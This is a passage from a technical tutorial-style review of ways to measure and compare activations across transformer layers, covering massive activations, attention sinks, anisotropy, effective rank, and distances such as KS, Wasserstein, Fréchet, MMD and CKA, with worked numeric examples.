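where h̄ is the average of the vector's d coordinates. A vector with a single non-zero coordinate has a kurtosis of nearly d, far above the Gaussian value of 3. The first token in LLaMA2-7B has a second huge coordinate, at about −1,507, and these two values alone put its kurtosis at about 2,500. An average of kurtosis over tokens will therefore jump at whichever layer these values appear, even if nothing happens to the other tokens. The median over tokens avoids this.

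Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that kurtosis can be high at ordinary tokens too. So there are two kinds of large value, and they need to be measured separately.

### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

An outlier coordinate is moderately large at many tokens. *LLM.int8()* (2022) increased interest in these coordinates by relating their appearance to model size and showing that they must be handled separately in 8-bit arithmetic. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied its criterion by counting a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude was above 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such coordinates and LLaMA2-13B had 25.

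A massive activation is a single very large value at one of a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. None of the outlier coordinates in the two LLaMA2 models had massive activations.

| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token, first full stop or line break |
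| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B (mixture of experts) | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, words like "and" and "of" |

The values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the value largest in magnitude in LLaMA2-13B had a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of the mean's magnitude.

In many models, the largest activation value in each layer rises suddenly in an early layer, stays roughly level through most of the network and falls near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this pattern to individual blocks in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 adds the huge values, and the MLP of layer 31 removes them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the huge values appear at layer 7 and disappear in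 the last two of its 36 layers. The blocks in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the level stretch is mostly one early output that the residual stream carries forward. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to one layer and the residual connections after it.

The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of their input together. For the few coordinates that spike, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the output is approximately

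$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where x is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction that all these coordinates share, and λ is a constant for each coordinate k. If the cosine between x and s rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the output becomes 64 times as large. Since s is shared, the coordinates spike together and in fixed proportions. The LLaMA2-7B recording of Sun, Chen and colleagues fits this well. Its four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, presumably two coordinates at each of two tokens, and the ratio within each pair is 1.7.

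In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the trigger more simply. They found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether massive activations appear. Both descriptions can be right if s lies close to that coordinate's axis.

The first token triggers this mechanism because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always 1, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training can move the result towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each vocabulary entry as the first token in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of entries produced massive activations in that position, but they rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can behave similarly because in some early heads they attend mostly to themselves.

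Some models depart from the pattern of an early jump and long plateau. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested a wide range of models with and without a special start token. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest activations grew in several steps through the middle layers, and in Gemma 7B with a start token, they peaked in the last layer. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations by the criterion above. Gemma 3 models had values that were too large for the fp16 format and became infinities.

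Architecture explains some of the differences. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared a standard Pythia-410M with a version that has gated attention, which lets the model scale down what its attention heads add to the residual stream. The largest activation was 17,536 in the standard model, at the first token in layer 8, and 378 in the gated one. Models that replace most of their attention layers with a linear form that takes less compute show another pattern. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports spikes before attention layers and plateaus between the spikes.

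### Attention sinks

Later tokens usually give a large share of their attention to the tokens with massive activations, whatever the text is about. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear after layer 2, and attention concentrates on the tokens that have them from layer 3 onwards.

Normalisation connects the two phenomena. Counting only its two largest coordinates, the first token's vector in LLaMA2-7B has a root mean square of about 46. After RMSNorm divides by this number, and before any learned scaling, the two values become 55 and −32, while a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so "Paris" and "the" would produce nearly the same normalised vector in first position, and therefore nearly the same key in each attention head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that many heads have learned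 queries that match this key better than the keys of other tokens. Such a head can attend to the first token by default when nothing else in the text is relevant.

Normalisation also lets large values grow further with little effect on the next block's output. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that this output depends much more on the direction of the stream vector than on its length. Once two coordinates dominate the vector, making them ten times larger barely changes the normalised copy.

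Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found massive activations at the first token of the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss, even though each of its attention heads has a learned option that absorbs attention without any token receiving it, which could make a sink unnecessary. In the 20-billion-parameter version, the strength of the sink alternates from layer to layer. They suggest this is because the layers alternate between full attention and attention to a short window, which often excludes the first token.

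### Anisotropy

Anisotropy means that a layer's vectors tend to point in similar directions. The traditional measure is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens, which is near 0 if the directions are spread evenly and 1 if they are all the same. Ethayarajh popularized the measure in 2019 by showing that GPT-2's vectors had high average similarity, especially in the upper layers. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few coordinates cause most of this similarity.

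Their point is easy to reproduce with made-up data. Take vectors with 768 coordinates, of which 767 are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The last coordinate is always 50. For two such vectors, the expected dot product is 2,500 and the squared lengths are about 3,267, so the cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{2{,}500}{3{,}267} \approx 0.77$$

Without the last coordinate, it would be about 0, because the vectors share one constant and are otherwise unrelated. Subtracting each coordinate's mean removes the effect here. Also dividing by the standard deviation prevents a large but variable coordinate from dominating. A curve of anisotropy over depth is much easier to interpret next to a second curve computed after this step, because the gap shows how much of the anisotropy comes from shared constants and large coordinates. Large coordinates also distort CKA.

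Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead use "anisotropy" for the share of the total squared length that lies along the single strongest direction. This measure and average cosine similarity can give completely different results. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other, and one vector has length 1,000 while the others have length 10. The average cosine similarity is 0, but the long vector contributes 1,000,000 of the total squared length of 1,009,900, so the strongest direction has a share of 99%. Massive activations produce this second kind of anisotropy, while outlier coordinates with a similar value at every token produce both kinds.

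### Effective rank and the dip in the middle layers

Effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a layer's vectors spread, comes from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the matrix's main directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p, and the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The effective rank is exp(H), where H is the entropy of each direction's share of the total variance. Three directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 3. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.639, and the effective rank is 1.9. Another common formula, 1/Σp², gives 1.5 for the same data because it counts weak directions less, so values from different papers aren't always comparable.

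Many papers plot H itself and call it matrix entropy. They also tend not to subtract the mean, so the average vector counts as a direction too. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) computed this entropy over the tokens within each text, using Wikipedia articles. In Pythia-410M it dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models. In BERT, which attends in both directions, entropy stayed high throughout.

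The results for Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent mechanism instead of attention, are less clear. *Layer by Layer* calls Mamba's curves flat in the main text, but in a figure caption it groups Mamba with Pythia as showing pronounced changes. An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), describes Mamba's middle layers as more stable than Pythia's.

Skean and colleagues interpreted the dip as a bottleneck in which the model discards unneeded detail. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a simpler cause, which is that the first token's vector becomes much longer. They measured this vector's length, the entropy and the strength of the attention sink in six models on 7,500 grade-school math problems. As the vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, usually within the first few layers, the entropy fell and the sink appeared. Layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy were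 correlated at −0.9. The curves were very similar on code, web text and harder math, and in Pythia-410M the change always came at layer 5.

They also proved that one very long vector must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. For any direction, the squared projections of all the vectors onto it add up to no more than the total along the strongest direction. Choosing the first token's own direction gives

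$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

where p₁ is the strongest direction's share and α is the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. In the example with 100 tokens, α is 0 and the bound is 99%. The effective rank is 1.1, but it rises to 99 if the first token is left out. Subtracting the mean doesn't help much, because the mean moves only a hundredth of the way towards the long vector.

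To test whether the long vector causes the dip, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first MLP in Llama 3 8B from adding anything to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sink disappeared. Some other models develop massive activations in several stages, and in those models the dip went away completely only when the researchers blocked every stage.

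This explanation also fits Skean and colleagues' observation that the dip appears after the residual additions, while the outputs of attention and the MLP show only mild compression. The long vector is in the residual stream, and the middle layers add little to it. The explanation may also account for BERT's flat curve, since no position in BERT is forced to attend only to itself.

A low effective rank therefore doesn't mean that the middle layers have lost information about the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer and found the best accuracy at 25–75% of the depth, where the dip also occurs. On 32 text-embedding tasks, Skean and colleagues found that the best middle layer beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues believe that compression helps with such tasks, but a dip that comes from one token isn't enough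 evidence that the other tokens' vectors are compressed.

Towards the end of the network, the entropy usually rises again as the first token becomes less dominant. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this mainly to the other tokens' vectors growing longer, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues emphasise late blocks that cancel the huge values. Both happen, and their relative contributions seem to vary by model. The same imbalance arises differently in Gemma 7B, where the first token's vector is long from the start and the other vectors shrink in the middle layers.

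The dip can disappear when each token position is analyzed separately. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's activations one token position at a time across 262,144 sentences, and found that entropy at a given position rose with depth. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the estimate comes from a trained autoencoder rather than from eigenvalues. The earlier result also concerns how tokens in the same text differ, whereas this one concerns how texts differ at the same position.

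Newer measurements also depend heavily on how the activations are processed. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from two models on 200 chatbot conversations. They kept the 30% of tokens at which the next token was hardest to predict, then averaged across blocks and conversations until 32 rows remained per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy was high in the first layer, fell sharply, and then climbed to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, entropy also started high, fell, and rose again, peaking at 0.469 at layer 28, but it was only 0.044 in the last layer. If the logarithms are natural, these values correspond to effective ranks of 1.6 and 1.04. Even the peak is very low for 32 rows, probably because averaging over many conversations leaves mostly what they have in common.

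Goel and colleagues used these scores to choose three layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct as input for a draft model in speculative decoding. This helped slightly, as the large model accepted 1.6–2.2% more draft tokens than with the usual choice of layers.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying among the data, even if the data lie on a curved surface. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone is enough to locate each one, but an effective rank of 2, because the circle extends equally in two directions.

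A common estimate uses each row's distances to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In a D-dimensional space, the number of points within distance r grows like r to the power D. If D is high, most neighbours are at almost the same distance, and the ratio r₂/r₁ is close to 1. If the points have roughly equal density at this small scale, the average logarithm of the ratio is 1/D, which gives

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

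An average of 0.1, for example, means about 10 dimensions. Valeriani and colleagues applied nearest-neighbour methods to protein and image transformers in 2023, and Cheng and colleagues applied them to language models in 2024. Both found that intrinsic dimension peaks and starts to fall well before the last layer.

Intrinsic dimension can peak at the same layer where matrix entropy dips. One extremely long vector can dominate the eigenvalues used to compute entropy, but it changes only one of the thousands of ratios averaged to estimate dimension. Duplicate rows are a problem for nearest-neighbour estimates. A special start token has the same vector in every text, so the nearest-neighbour distance r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Removing the start token fixes this, but texts that begin with the same words also produce duplicate rows.

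### Similar curves, different effects

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them where they first appear. Setting four of these values to zero in LLaMA2-7B ruined its predictions, while setting them to their averages over 100 texts had almost no effect. They concluded that the values act as constants the model needs.

Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models, with a start token in every text. Replacing the values with their averages again did almost no harm, but the effect of removing them varied enormously:

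| Model | Largest values over depth | Perplexity on WikiText | After setting them to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Jump early, stay level, fall at the end | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | Similar, but in slightly more gradual steps | 10.89 | 110 |
| Falcon-2-11B | Rise in several steps in the middle layers | 4.91 | 5.28 |

Owen and colleagues call the apparent link in the table between the shape of the curve and the damage a weak pattern, and they report exceptions. Closely related models can also differ. Removing the values raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B.

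The size of the peak is no better as a guide to how well a model works. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in their results measures how widespread attention sinks are:

| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
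| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training data | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

Two of the models still had attention sinks even though their peaks were far smaller, so a model can produce sinks without such large peaks. The model with the largest peak predicted text slightly worse than the standard one. Doubling the training data improved the predictions and halved the peak.

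## Distances between the activation distributions of two layers

Two layers can have the same average vector length while their values are spread very differently. Distances between distributions detect more of these differences than a single summary number does. The distances below are all unpaired, so they ignore which text produced which vector.

### One coordinate

Suppose a coordinate has the values 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2 on five tokens at layer A, and 2, 10, 1, 4 and 3 at layer B. The first step is to sort both lists:

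| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Layer B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the share of each list that lies at or below a threshold and takes the largest difference over all thresholds. At a threshold of 2, the shares are 60% for A and 40% for B. No threshold gives a larger difference, so the statistic is 0.2. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 when one layer's values all lie below the other's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how well a single direction separates two sets of activations.

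The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance is the average difference between values of the same rank, which here is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 6)/5 = 2. Matching by rank turns one list into the other with the least total movement, and it doesn't depend on which token each value came from. *What Comes Next?* (2023) explains that the distance is in the units of the quantity itself, so a distance of 2 means the values have to move by 2 on average.

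If the 10 were 1,000, the Wasserstein distance would be 200 but the KS statistic would still be 0.2. Massive activations therefore barely affect the KS statistic, but they can account for nearly all of a Wasserstein distance.

Both measures can also compare a coordinate with a fixed reference. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) standardises each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1, then measures their Wasserstein distance from a standard Gaussian. Standardising removes differences in centre and scale, so the distance depends only on the distribution's shape. Comparing a coordinate between two layers makes sense for the residual stream, whose coordinates the layers share, but not for MLP neurons.

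### Thousands of tests and millions of tokens

The KS statistic comes with a significance test, which estimates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much by chance. *You've Changed* (2025) notes that the test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and is sensitive to differences in mean, spread and shape.

Testing a layer's 4,096 coordinates at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 205 false alarms even if nothing differed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares GPT-2 Medium's neurons on a Melville story and on GPT-4's imitations of it, and describes a correction of this kind with a threshold of 0.001/98,304. But its count of 27,122 significant neurons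 seems to use the uncorrected 0.05, and it gives its largest effect size as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another, so its findings are unreliable.

The correction does little to help with large recordings. For two samples of n values each, the KS test at threshold α finds a difference when the statistic D satisfies approximately

$$D > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}$$

With the corrected threshold, D must exceed 0.11 to be significant for 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0035 for a million. If the values are Gaussian, D reaches 0.0035 when the means differ by less than 1% of a standard deviation. Any two layers of a trained model differ by at least that much somewhere, so we learn almost nothing from finding that they are "significantly different".

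The p-values are also too small when many tokens come from the same document, unless the test resamples whole documents. The test assumes that the two samples are independent, so it is best to use different texts for the two layers.

The important quantity is the size of the difference. D itself measures this, as does the Wasserstein distance divided by the standard deviation. Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, is more familiar, but it is 0 whenever the means are equal, even if one layer's values are ten times as spread out. A researcher can also decide beforehand how much difference to tolerate. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) does this when checking whether the values of Llama neurons are close to Gaussian, because a test for exact normality would be "overly strict".

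### Whole vectors

Two layers can have the same activation distribution on each coordinate but different joint distributions. This can happen when two coordinates rise together in layer A, but one rises as the other falls in layer B. Detecting the difference requires a distance that compares all the coordinates jointly.

**Fréchet distance.** This distance fits a Gaussian to each cloud and compares the two Gaussians. It is best known as a way to judge image generators. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the formula as

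$$\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\left(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

where μ is a layer's mean vector, Σ its covariance matrix, and Tr the sum of the diagonal entries. If both clouds vary along the same main directions, the second part is just the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations. For a single coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 3 in one layer, and mean 5 and standard deviation 7 in the other, the result is 3² + 4² = 25. *AEGIS* (2026) ignores correlations between coordinates and uses this simpler form to limit how far each layer drifts while a vision-language model learns to control a robot.

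The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. A coordinate that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has a Fréchet distance of 0 from a standard Gaussian, although the KS statistic between them is 0.34. Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua (2026), in *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics*, found that practical transformers keep their activations close to Gaussian through the early and middle layers, but only when the input vectors are Gaussian, which is not guaranteed for real text.

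Estimating the distance also requires many more vectors than there are coordinates. *PhyloSDF* (2026) gives the same warning about covariance estimates in general. If two samples of n vectors come from the same standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the true distance is 0, but the expected estimate is roughly d²/(2n). With 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 independent vectors, that is about 84, or 2% of the total variance. The distance between two halves of the same layer's recording is therefore a useful baseline.

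A single total distance doesn't show which directions it comes from. Lee and Kim split the distance into contributions from separate directions that add up to the total. In a comparison of generated and real images using 2,048 features, one direction accounted for 24% of the distance. The same method could show how much of the distance between two language-model layers comes from a few outlying coordinates.

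**Sliced Wasserstein distance.** Computing the full Wasserstein distance means matching each vector in one layer's set to a vector in the other's so that the total movement is as small as possible. With n vectors per layer, an exact solution takes time that grows roughly with n³. The sampling error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions, so halving it in 16 dimensions takes about 65,000 times as many vectors.

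The sliced version projects both clouds onto a random direction, sorts the results as in the five-number example, and averages the distance over many directions. This takes much less computation, but it can miss a difference confined to one direction out of thousands, because a random direction will be almost at right angles to it. *LaCoOT* (2024) instead measures the distance along the direction in which the two clouds differ most. It trains networks to keep this distance small between each block's input and output so that some blocks can be removed.

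**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This measure asks whether vectors are closer to others from their own layer than to those from the other layer. Closeness is usually a Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average kernel value within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average between A and B. If the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.4. With unlimited data, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. That paper also avoids using every frame of a robot's activity, because neighbouring frames are correlated and the estimate assumes independent samples.

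The bandwidth σ determines how near two vectors must be to count as close. If it is tiny, nearly every kernel value is 0 and so is the MMD. If it is huge, the MMD depends almost entirely on the difference in means. A common choice is the median distance between vectors, which *Deep learning driven framework for optimization of polycrystalline microstructures* (2026) computes from its reference data. Scores for several pairs of layers are comparable only if they all use the same bandwidth. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) also tries the dot product as a kernel, which reduces the squared MMD to the squared distance between the means.

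One way to compare two layers is to train a classifier to tell which layer a vector came from. If the two distributions are the same, it should be right about half the time on new texts. A linear classifier can miss differences in spread, and a more flexible one may need more data. The test is also too easy for most pairs of layers. If a classifier is right 100% of the time both for layers 5 and 6 and for layers 5 and 20, its accuracy doesn't show which pair is further apart.

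The amount of computing and the data that must be kept differ a lot:

| Measure | Computing, for n vectors with d coordinates | What to keep from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| KS or Wasserstein for each coordinate | d × n log n | A quantile sketch per coordinate |
| Fréchet | nd² + d³ | Each layer's mean and covariance, which a program can update as it records |
| Sliced Wasserstein, with m directions | mn(d + log n) | A quantile sketch per direction, if the directions are chosen in advance |
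| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | n²d | A random sample of vectors |
| Linear classifier | nd per pass through the data | A random sample of vectors |

### A layer multiplied by 3

Let layer B be layer A with every number multiplied by 3. Every angle between two inputs is the same in both layers, every distance is three times as long, and each input keeps the same nearest neighbours. RMSNorm would also turn both layers into the same normalised copy before the next block. Yet all the distances are large. The following values are for a layer A with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

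| Measure | Value for A and 3A | Value for identical distributions |
|---|---|---|
| KS, for each coordinate | 0.24 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, for each coordinate | 1.6 standard deviations of A | 0 |
| Fréchet | 16,384 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, with σ equal to the median distance in both layers together | 0.10 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, with σ equal to the median distance within A | 0.45 | 0 |
| Best linear classifier | 62% correct | 50% |
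| Classifier that uses vector length | almost 100% correct | 50% |

The Fréchet distance is four times the average squared length of A's vectors, because each vector has to move twice its own length. The two MMD scores come from the same data and differ only in bandwidth.

This example resembles real models, where the magnitude of the residual stream usually grows with depth. A large distance between an early and a late layer may therefore reflect little more than a change of scale.

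Normalising the layers first removes this effect. Dividing every vector by its own length makes A and B identical and stops a few very long vectors from dominating, but it also removes any real differences in length between tokens. Dividing a whole layer by one number keeps those differences, but the number should be the median length, because a few very long vectors can inflate the root mean square. If one token in 200 has a vector of length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the root mean square length is about 71, and dividing by it would shrink the ordinary vectors to a length of about 0.014.

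Standardising each coordinate removes all differences in means and variances. KS then depends only on the shape of each coordinate's distribution, and the Fréchet distance depends only on correlations between coordinates. Computing a distance both with and without normalisation is often useful, because a large drop after normalisation shows that scale accounted for much of the original difference.

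*Hopscotch* (2025) removes attention blocks from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rescales the model to compensate. The paper measures the MMD between hidden states in the original and modified models. Compared with removal alone, rescaling lowered the MMD from 0.62 to 0.40 at layer 28 and from 0.26 to 0.11 at layer 19, but only from 0.35 to 0.34 at layer 4. The distributions clearly moved closer together at most layers, but some of the improvement may come from a better match in vector length. MMD also doesn't pair vectors by token, so it can't show whether each token's vector moved closer to its own original.

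### How far apart consecutive layers are

*Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (Quemy, 2026) compares the Wasserstein distance between consecutive layers with how far the tokens' vectors actually move. If the two are equal, the vectors moved no farther than necessary to turn one layer's distribution into the next. Quemy recorded Pythia-160M's activations at 242,015 token positions from WikiText and averaged the vectors for each vocabulary entry, which left 25,268 points per layer. Most of the tests used 16 principal directions and separate samples of 4,000 points from each layer.

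Even two samples from the same layer are some distance apart, so Quemy subtracted this baseline from each result. Quemy treated a result as measurable only if the baseline was at most 30% of the distance being measured. In several middle layers, the baseline was more than twice the distance left after removing the shift common to all tokens.

That common shift accounted for 60–71% of the average squared movement at seven of the 12 steps between layers, and for about 99% at the last one. At these steps, the difference between the layers' means accounts for most of the movement and takes far less computation. After removing the shift, Quemy could measure only four steps. At three of them, the squared movement was about as small as possible, within the measurement's precision of 10–15%. At the other, it was 14–27% larger than necessary. Because the points are averages over many contexts, the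 results may not hold for individual tokens.

### Layers of different width

None of the distances between whole activation distributions works for a layer with 768 coordinates and one with 4,096, because one layer's vectors can't be subtracted from the other's. The results are also meaningless for two separately trained models of the same width, because the models don't share coordinates.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids both problems by comparing distances within each cloud. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) used it to match words across languages, based on a generalisation of optimal transport that Mémoli published in 2011. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, writes it as

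$$\min_T \sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\left|C_{1,ik}-C_{2,jl}\right|^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{kl}$$

Here C₁ holds the distances between points in the first cloud, C₂ holds those in the second, and T gives how much of point i is matched to point j. If each cloud has three points that are 3, 4 and 5 apart, the minimum is 0, even if the layers have different widths. If the last distance in the second cloud is 6 instead, the minimum is 2/9, or about 0.22.

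Rotating or shifting all of a layer's activations together doesn't change the distance. Scaling them does, unless the distances within each layer are first divided by their average, in which case A and 3A are at distance 0. The measure doesn't require activations from the same sentence to be matched, so it can give a low score while matching a sentence about rivers in one layer to a sentence about tax in the other. The usual algorithm takes time proportional to n³ for n points and may not find the best matching. In one test in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024), reducing the sample from 3,600 points to 1,000 cut the time for each comparison from two minutes to five seconds.

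Gao and colleagues used this distance to compare BERT's 12 blocks with one another, before and after fine-tuning the model to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The pretrained model had no major differences between blocks. After fine-tuning, an automatic clustering method split the blocks into two groups, 1–8 and 9–12. The last block had begun to differ from the others by training step 300, and blocks 9 to 11 followed between steps 3,000 and 15,000. Versions with up to 95% of their weights removed had a weaker form of the same pattern.

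The break at block 9 is probably real, since CKA grouped the blocks similarly, though less clearly. But it doesn't show what changed. The distribution of distances between reviews also began to differ at block 9, so a change in the overall spread of the vectors could partly explain the break.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, controlled for scale by dividing all distances by their average. They took 256 passages, averaged each passage's activations at every layer, and computed both the Gromov-Wasserstein distance and CKA for every pair of layers. The table gives rank correlations across the pairs:

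| Quantities correlated | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein and CKA | −0.47 | −0.68 | −0.86 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein and number of layers apart | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| CKA and number of layers apart | −0.82 | −0.89 | −0.48 |

The negative correlations between the Gromov-Wasserstein distance and CKA are expected, because CKA measures similarity. The two measures mostly agree on which layers are alike in Pythia, but they agree much less in OLMo-2. One possible reason is that CKA pairs each passage with itself across the two layers, while the Gromov-Wasserstein distance can match it to any other passage.

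## Similarity of two layers on the same inputs

Paired measures can show whether two layers arrange the same inputs alike, which the distances in the previous section cannot. These measures often give different scores for the same two layers, because each is unaffected by different changes to the activations. Average cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of each vector. CKA stays the same when a whole layer is rotated or rescaled, and CCA stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of a layer. These properties follow from the formulas, and a small example can show most of them.

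Take four inputs and two layers with two coordinates each. Let a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1). Layer X has columns a and b, and layer Y has columns a and c:

| Input | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The two layers have the same first coordinate, and their second coordinates are uncorrelated. Every column already has a mean of 0, but with real data, all the linear measures below except cosine similarity require subtracting each column's mean first.

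### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure takes the cosine of the angle between a token's vectors at the two layers,

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert y_i \rVert}$$

and averages it over tokens. In the example it is 1 for inputs 1 and 2 and 0 for inputs 3 and 4, so the average is 0.5.

This works only if both layers use the same coordinates, as layers in one model's residual stream do. Otherwise, even a rotated copy of a layer can score 0 or below against the original.

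Neighbouring layers score high partly because each layer adds to the stream and doesn't replace it. If an update is at right angles to the stream and r times as long, the cosine between the old and new vectors is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

For r = 0.3 this is 0.96, and after ten such layers it is still 0.65. Large constant coordinates also raise the score, as they do for anisotropy, so it helps to subtract each layer's mean vector first.

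Cosine similarity takes little compute, and some people try it first. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) describes a compression method that groups a model's layers by similarity before fusing them. The method uses cosine similarity by default and switches to CKA when the cosine scores don't produce a usable grouping. The thresholds for switching can vary widely without changing which measure the method uses for any of the 13 models in the paper.

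### Regression and CCA

Perhaps a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear transformations, because the next layer can undo them. Suppose that layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged. So X and XA are equally useful to a network that can learn its weights freely.

Linear regression goes halfway. It predicts each column of X from the columns of Y and reports the share of X's variance that the prediction explains:

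$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

Here and below, ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, Y predicts column a perfectly and column b not at all, so R² is 0.5. Any invertible transformation of Y leaves R² unchanged, because B can undo it, but a transformation of X can change R².

Regression also gives different results depending on which layer is used to predict the other. If Y had only column a, X would predict Y perfectly, but Y would explain only half of X. This can be useful, for example, for checking whether a later layer has lost something an earlier layer contained.

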